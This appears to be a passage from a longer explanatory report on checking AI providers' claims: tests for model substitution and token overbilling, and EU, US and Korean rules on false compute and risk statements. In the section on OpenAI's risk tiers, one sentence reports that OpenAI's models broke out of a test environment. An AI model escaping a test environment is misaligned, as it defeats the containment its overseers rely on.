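Gao and colleagues used longer answers and measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token or character. They tested the method on models they had altered themselves, for example by lowering the precision. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, its median detection rate across the alterations was 77.4 percent.

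They then tested 31 endpoints (particular models on particular services) from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those produced by Meta's published parameters. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, so running at ordinary 16-bit precision was not enough to fail. All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's failed, while all of Microsoft's passed. The test does not show why an endpoint failed, and a provider might have lowered the precision, added a watermark or made a software error. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publishing it.

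### Where the tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could escape such tests. They found that running a model at lower precision is hard to detect. Classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks were little help either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 percent with 8-bit numbers.

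Providers can also avoid detection by mixing answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute. When Cai and colleagues drew 20 percent of the answers from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the distance test flagged the mixture in about 5 percent of trials, the same rate as for an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Asking the model for its name does not help, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one.

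A stronger check uses log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. They shift with small changes in the parameters, but they also vary somewhat with the hardware and software. The tester also needs a copy of the model for comparison, and in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not return log probabilities.

Cai and colleagues consider confidential computing the most promising approach. It could prove to customers that a chip is running the right parameters, and in their trial with 64 simultaneous requests it reduced tokens per second by less than 3 percent. Customers would have to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider, and the provider would have to agree to offer the proof.

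Closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude are harder to check because nobody outside the company has a reference copy. Testers use the developer's own service as the reference instead. This can expose a reseller that swaps in a different model, but not a developer that gives every customer the same cheaper version. To check the developer, an outsider can only save its model's answers and test later whether the model has changed.

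### Audits of resellers

The most detailed audit of resellers is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers shadow APIs, the paper's term for unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to diagnostic questions with those of known models.

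In a trial with known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance does not explain the 11 that were flagged. Identifying the substitute is harder. Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high. A separate distance test also found that these endpoints differed from GPT-5, so the resellers probably served a different model, but the fingerprint test may have misidentified it.

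An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37 percent on medical exam questions there, compared with 84 percent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. Paying more did not protect customers, since price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

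Zhang and colleagues did not ask the resellers for an explanation, because asking might have changed the resellers' behavior. They call the mismatches deceptive claims but say that these do not establish intent. A reseller's own supplier might have deceived it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which proposes another test, lists misrepresentation, misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes.

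Newer tests address some of the weaknesses that Cai and colleagues found. The test in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts so obscure that the genuine model barely knows them or consistently gets them wrong in the same way. Other models are less likely to give the same answers. Suppose the genuine model contradicts its own earlier answers on at most 10 percent of questions. If a reseller's model contradicts those answers on 40 of 200 questions, the probability that the genuine model would produce at least that many contradictions is below 1 in 10,000.

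In trials with 16 models, this method caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and raised no false alarms. In simulations, a version that repeats the questions detected 95 percent of cases in which the reseller swapped only 15 percent of requests. The questions look like ordinary requests and are easy to replace, so a reseller would struggle to recognise them. When Fang and colleagues tested 28 real endpoints on six platforms, 7 did not match the advertised model.

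Miao and colleagues reduced the cost further with questions almost as simple as "Pick red or blue". Their test sends five such questions 50 times each, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. The test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time for those models. But a change in the instructions or settings could make an endpoint running the right model fail. A failed test is therefore a good reason to question a reseller, but weak evidence of fraud.

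The researchers chose which services to test, so the shares that failed are not estimates for the whole market. They are even weaker evidence about developers, because the researchers used the developers' own services as the standard of comparison.

### Why charging by the token rewards overstatement

A provider can also serve the right model but overstate the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer receives the same word but pays for two extra tokens. The provider's computing cost does not change, so the extra revenue is almost all profit.

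Suppose a customer pays $10 per million tokens and receives this one-word answer a million times:

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 2 | 4 |
| Bill at $10 per million tokens | $20 | $40 |
| Bill at $2.50 per million characters | $20 | $20 |

Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A provider that advertises a price 20 percent below its rival's and reports 25 percent more tokens earns as much from each answer as the rival does, but looks cheaper and attracts more customers.

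One remedy is to make providers disclose the probability of each token, since a model would rarely split "Damascus" into four tokens. A dishonest provider could still overcharge by reporting a longer split that looks plausible, without solving the hard computational problem of finding the longest one. Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that a simple method could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2 percent when the model chose freely among unlikely tokens, and by 0.28 percent when its choice was more restricted. They do not accuse any company of overcharging.

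One proposal is to charge by the character instead of by the token. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a dishonest provider would report the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. Any token can also be split into single characters, so its price must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. Among schemes that add up a price for each token, charging by the character is therefore the only kind that removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split.

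The drawback is that a provider's costs still depend on tokens, so text that needs many tokens for few characters, as in some languages, would be less profitable. Providers could keep their average profit margin by basing the new price on the average number of tokens per character, as the $2.50 in the example does for "Damascus".

Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a provider could secretly make a model more long-winded, for instance by adding an instruction to every request. The token count on the bill would still be correct. Each of the five methods the researchers tried on open-weight models made answers more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on average.

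One test for padded answers sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with added text that encourages a longer answer. A normal answer gets much longer, but one that the provider has already padded has less room to grow. In laboratory trials without padding, the false-alarm rate averaged below 2 percent. Seven of 15 real services that offered GPT models showed signs of padding.

That result is weaker than it looks. The four services that sold the older GPT-4o mini all passed, and all seven alarms came from the 11 that sold newer models. Chen and colleagues had set up the test on different, open-weight models, so newer GPT models may simply respond less to the addition. All 15 services were third-party providers, so there is no comparison with OpenAI's own service. Chen and colleagues do not claim that any of the seven padded answers deliberately. Customers can limit their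 losses by capping answer length or total spending, though a cap does not show whether a provider is padding.

### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

Customers cannot use the character count or the length test to check reasoning they never see. Suppose a model writes 2,600 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token answer. At $10 per million tokens, the customer owes 2.9 cents. If the provider reports 3,900 reasoning tokens instead, the bill rises 45 percent, to 4.2 cents, for the same answer.

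Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit that keeps most of the reasoning secret:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts its tokens and blocks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It combines these into a cryptographic hash and gives the hash to an outside auditor, so it can't alter any token later without being caught.
3. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a random selection of the blocks and checks them against the hash.
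4. Two classifiers judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. If the blocks look suspicious, the auditor checks more of them, and accuses the provider only if none of these checks clears it.

The hash stops the provider from billing for tokens that it never submitted, and the classifiers check for meaningless filler. The audit detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated bills when false tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one. When false tokens added only 10 percent, it detected 40.1 percent. On genuine reasoning, the classifiers were wrong 12 and 17 percent of the time, partly because such reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the answer. Checking more blocks before accusing a provider should reduce these errors.

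Repeated audits would help detect small overcharges. If a provider inflated every bill by 10 percent and each audit had a 0.599 probability of missing it, the probability that at least one of ten independent audits would catch it is 1 − 0.599¹⁰, or about 99 percent. But an honest provider would also face ten chances of a false accusation, so the auditor would have to look for a pattern of failed audits rather than rely on a single failure.

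The audit requires the customer to trust the auditor and the provider to cooperate. It also cannot prove that the model produced the reasoning the provider supplies. *Predictive Auditing* proposes estimating the length of the hidden reasoning instead and comparing the estimate with the bill. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, examined both methods and a third, statistical one, and concluded that each relies on evidence the provider controls. Regulators have the same problem when they check a developer's compute figures only against other figures from the same developer.

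There is less evidence about real bills than about model substitution. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier audit of commercial gateways (services that pass requests on to several companies' models) in which bills deviated by up to 62.8 percent. None of these studies shows that a leading developer has overstated its hidden tokens.

### Faults, permitted changes and deception

In August 2025 many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening the model to save money. In September Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The second put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the third interfered with how the model chose its next token. Anthropic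 said it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers.

Outsiders can't check this account against Anthropic's logs, but it is plausible. A company trying to cut costs unnoticed would probably avoid a change that put stray Thai characters in its answers. If the account is true, the poor answers were an honest error, but customers still received worse service than they had paid for. The tests described above would probably have missed the misdirected requests at 0.8 percent. At 16 percent, the method of Fang and colleagues might have detected them, but it could not have distinguished a bug from a deliberate substitution.

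Providers disclose some changes, and these are neither faults nor deception. Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024, only two had announced changes that could affect the answers. Together AI said it used quantisation, and Fireworks AI said it sometimes reused stored answers to similar questions. One of Fireworks' endpoints failed the test, but a customer who had read the company's documentation would have had some warning. Whether an undisclosed change breaks a contract or consumer law depends largely on what the provider promised.

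OpenAI's routing of ChatGPT conversations is harder to classify. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month, paying users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

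OpenAI had therefore disclosed the general policy, and it gave safety, not cost, as the reason. But it did not tell users when the switch happened, so someone who had selected GPT-4o could reasonably think that GPT-4o had written every answer. For those users the omission was misleading, even if OpenAI did not intend to deceive them.

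## What must developers tell regulators, and what if it is false?

Customers who suspect they have received the wrong model usually have to test it from outside, but regulators can demand answers and, in some places, fine a company for a false one. The EU requires developers to document their training compute and can fine them for almost any misleading answer. The American state laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, so a developer could misstate its compute or costs without breaking the laws' rules on false statements.

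### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them during that year.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of knowing that it will, whichever comes first. A developer that plans a four-month run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore can't wait for the run to finish before notifying the Commission. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

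If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that its developer has not reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative. It can also act on an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders could compare that list with their own estimates, such as Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and ask about any that are missing.

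Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, even for models below the threshold. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, including the number of parameters, the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It does not require developers to state what the model cost. The shorter set of documents for companies that build products on the model omits both cost and compute.

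Developers have to show the AI Office this documentation only when it asks. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but records 9.9 × 10²⁴. It sends no notification, and the false figure can stay in its files for years without any regulator reading it.

Developers that release a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from keeping this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight developer that understates its compute could therefore appear to escape both duties.

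Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, including evaluation results, before putting it on the market.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether a developer complies. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, list the information required, and warn of possible fines. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

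If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

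Such tests would help more with capability claims than with compute, which performance reveals only roughly.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Which false answers can the EU punish?

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for developers that have "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This wording covers every kind of misreporting. A false FLOP total is incorrect, and a form with the compute line left blank is incomplete. If a developer counts only the final pre-training run and doesn't disclose that, the total is at least misleading, even if it is accurate for that run.

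The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove intent, which outsiders can rarely observe. A developer whose engineer used a sensible method and documented it would probably not be fined if the compute estimate turned out to be wrong. A developer might be fined if its engineer used the chips' 16-bit speed to estimate compute for an 8-bit run and it never checked the result.

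The phrase about misleading information is in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so a developer could argue that it applies only to answers to those requests and not to notifications. This argument would rarely help much, because another clause allows fines for breaching the Act's other duties. A developer that hides a model above the threshold has failed to notify, and one that falsifies its documentation has arguably failed to keep the documentation that Article 53 requires. The argument would be more useful to a developer that notifies the Commission of a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure is 5 × 10²⁵, because it has correctly placed the model above the threshold and could claim that it has done what Article 52 requires.

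A developer's public claims, such as a false training cost in a launch post, are not information supplied to the Commission unless the developer repeats them to the Commission.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. At OpenAI's leaked 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, the maximum would be about $392 million. If a false report were worth $50 million to a company of that size, and being caught meant losing that gain and paying the maximum fine, a detection chance of about 11 percent would be enough to deter it.

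Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. This contradicts Article 101, which sets one maximum for all these breaches. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which, as Mondaq explains, covers false information that providers of AI systems give to national authorities and certification bodies.

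The Commission may well fine less than the maximum. It has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and let the developer respond before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. She wrote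 about enforcing the Act that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure looks like the total for both groups.

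The safety questions covered model security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks.

None of the public descriptions mentions questions about training compute or cost. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and a developer can't do that without estimating its compute. But the EU seems to have first used its powers to ask about the summer's hacking incidents and copyright, rather than the accuracy of FLOP counts.

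The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, companies do not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine them for a false answer. For developers of general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines both for failing to comply with a request and for a misleading reply, so a developer that ignored a request because of its title would risk a fine.

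Virkkunen also said that developers' warnings about the dangers of their own products might be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If regulators believe such warnings, developers have more to lose by exaggerating a danger.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal investigation, finding or fine as a result of the requests. The requests are a preliminary step, and three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind.

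### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main US reporting laws for the largest models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028.

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Stricter duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

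California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a short transparency report when they release a new model. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Frontier developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. California gives them 15 days to do this, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger, all three states' laws require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

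Large developers have further duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- They must add to each transparency report a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.

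These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

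None of the three laws requires developers to report training compute, parameter counts, energy use or costs to the state, although a developer has to know its compute to tell whether the law applies to it. If a developer just above 10²⁶ operations breaks the law by sending nothing, it looks the same to the agency as a developer just below that threshold, which does not have to send anything.

New York and Illinois come closer to a register of developers, because they require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the state's new AI office to decide what else the statement must contain and to consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for training compute without a new law, but the act does not require it to.

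The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare different models' results, but would not help anyone find out whether those results are true. From 2028, however, large developers in Illinois will have to pay for an independent audit each year.

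In all three states, developers may black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they blacked out and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. If a developer did mention its training compute in a risk report, it could try to black out the figure in the public version as a trade secret.

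### Which false statements do the states ban?

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois copied both bans almost word for word.

| False statement | EU, if made to the Commission | California, New York and Illinois |
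|---|---|---|
| "Training took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP" | Covered | Not covered on its own |
| "Training cost $6 million" | Probably covered | Not covered on its own |
| "The model solves 90 percent of coding tasks" | Covered | Usually not covered |
| "The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" | Covered | Covered |
| "We tested the model as our framework requires" | Covered | Covered for large developers |

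A false compute figure could still lead to a violation of state law in the US. For example, a developer might write that its new model needs no fresh risk assessment because it used less compute than the last one. That is a statement about risk, even though the false part is the compute figure. A developer's framework might also promise new tests whenever compute rises by a certain factor. If the developer understated the increase, it would mislead readers about whether it had kept that promise.

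Hiding that the law applies would be a different kind of violation. A large developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but claimed 9 × 10²⁵ might publish no framework and no risk summaries. The state could penalise it for the missing documents, though not for the false number. To penalise it for the missing documents, the state would have to establish the true figure, and these laws give it no power comparable to the EU's powers to request information and evaluate models.

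SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that the definitions apply.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless, but had hardly tested it, would meet the first condition and probably fail the second. In practice this may come close to the EU's rule, since both excuse a mistake only if the developer was careful.

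New York's original RAISE Act prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. That ban would have covered a false compute figure in any of those documents, whether or not it concerned catastrophic risk, but only with proof that the developer knew it was false. The version that replaced it covers fewer subjects but is stricter about careless false statements.

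### How much would a violation cost?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. If either state added a question about compute to the form, this is the penalty that would most clearly apply to a false answer.

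These are small sums for the companies. With a gain of $50 million, as before, a penalty of $1 million deters a false report only if the chance of detection is at least 98 percent. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, and the legislature cut it to $1 million when it added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. At $10 million, the chance of detection would still have had to be at least 83 percent, far higher than any available check could achieve.

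Smaller frontier developers may face no penalty under these laws for a false statement about risk. The laws ban all frontier developers from making such statements, but in all three states the main penalty clause covers only large ones. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million. A well-funded start-up could pay for that while earning less than $500 million a year. If it lied about catastrophic risk, the state would need another law to punish it.

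### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned missing risk assessments rather than a false number. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute.

OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

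OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models gave no tiers and had no sections that matched the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, the source of Astra's "critical" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objected that that framework has no assessment for loss of control, although OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that summer.

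The law lets each company write its own rules, but Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It said that its approach to serious risks is based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

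This reply is reasonable for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a more alarming rating than many companies would have liked to give. The rating came from a different document, but that hardly misled readers about the danger. The reply is weaker for loss of control, because if the Preparedness Framework does not cover that risk, an assessment under it can't replace the one OpenAI had promised.

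OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That could satisfy its own framework, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of assessments under their frameworks. On the facts Forlini reports, the Midas Project's reading of the law is therefore the stronger one. Its claim is still an accusation by a campaigning group, and only the attorney general can ask a court to impose the penalty. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, about what it earned every two hours in 2025.

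If the accusation is correct, the misreporting is an omission. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by promising less, since the law does not require risk tiers. Penalizing developers for breaking their own rules encourages them to follow those rules, but also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

### The federal rule that President Trump revoked

The US federal government briefly required AI companies to report training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and give the results of their safety tests.

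In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the department each quarter if they planned such a training run, or a very large computing cluster, within the next six months. The department could then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company would also have had to confirm for some time that it had nothing new to report.

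That last requirement would have closed a gap in the state laws. A developer hiding a new training run would have had to sign a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than silence. However, the department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No general federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, but it is only a discussion draft and imposes no duties.

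A much older federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its responsibility, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It could cover false figures for compute or cost, even if the company volunteered them, because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. But a developer that tells the agency nothing does not normally break this law, and a prosecutor has to prove that the company knew its statement was false. Selective accounting would be hard to prosecute where nobody has defined what "training compute" includes.

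### South Korea's approach

South Korea also uses compute to decide which developers must report to the government, but its penalties are very low. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meets some other criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand documents and investigate suspected breaches.

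The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act reserves it for a few breaches, such as disobeying an order to correct a violation, and filing a false report is not one of them. The ministry would first have to discover the falsehood and order the developer to correct it, and could impose a fine only if the developer refused. The government has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The fine would do almost nothing to deter a company that stood to gain $50 million, though an official finding might damage its reputation.

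### Employees who report false figures

Regulators can rarely check a compute figure from outside, so an employee who knows the true figure may be their best source. Whether the law protects that employee depends on their job and where they work.

People who work with a developer can use the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool to report suspected violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, for example if the developer's documentation does not match the model's behaviour. The AI Office also accepts complaints about some AI systems, and two of its three channels require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google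 and Meta systems*.

The EU's general whistleblower rules forbid retaliation, and the AI Act extends them to people who report breaches of the Act. But most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for reporting a breach would probably have to rely on American law.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that it has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal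 reporting channel and tell whoever made a report each month what they have done about it.

The engineer who adds up the FLOP, or the accountant who pays for the chips, is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. Under an express provision of SB 53, California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of the act. This helps if the company has hidden a model that the act covers, but it helps less if the company has only given the public a false training cost, because the employee would then need reasonable grounds to believe that this broke some other law. Contractors have less protection under SB 53 because the legislature removed them from its whistleblower rules.

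Illinois protects the same group of employees and also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. Its law doesn't include California's special rule on the burden of proof. The original version of the New York law prohibited retaliation, but the amended law has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction | What developers must report | False statements the law penalises | Maximum penalty |
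|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP; compute and energy documentation on request; answers to the Commission's questions | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, if intentional or negligent | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Risk framework and summaries, safety incidents; no compute figure | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
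| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California, plus false information in the disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers; $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement |
| Illinois, in stages from 2027 | As in New York, plus annual audits from 2028 | As in New York | As in New York |
| United States, federal | No general duty to report compute since January 2025 | Knowingly and wilfully false statements to a federal agency | Five years in prison, plus fines |
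| South Korea | Results of risk management for systems of at least 10²⁶ FLOP that meet other criteria | No specific fine for a false report | 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying a corrective order |

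## What law protects customers and investors from false claims?

A developer that exaggerates a benchmark score or understates a training cost usually breaks none of the AI laws described above, since SB 53 and its counterparts mainly ban false statements about catastrophic risk. But older laws still apply, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims about any product and securities law forbids misleading investors about any company. These laws have no compute threshold, so they apply to a start-up selling a simple chatbot as much as to OpenAI.

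### When is a claim deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy that the agency adopted in 1983, a company deceives customers if three conditions hold:

1. It says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead them.
2. They are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
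3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "solves 90 percent of coding tasks". The model reached 90 percent with five attempts at each task, and customers who let it try once get 70 percent. The number is true, but the claim can still be unlawful because the FTC looks at the overall impression, and most readers would expect 90 percent in ordinary use. The agency also presumes that explicit claims about a product are material. A footnote about the five attempts protects the developer only if customers are likely to notice and understand it.

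The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, so an honest error can count as deception. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that guessed 90 percent without running a test would break this rule even if the guess was right.

Developers are harder to punish for silence than for false claims. A half-truth can be deceptive, but a developer does not normally deceive customers by never mentioning its training compute.

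The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of winning refunds in court. It can still seek refunds for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but the process is slower. Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000.

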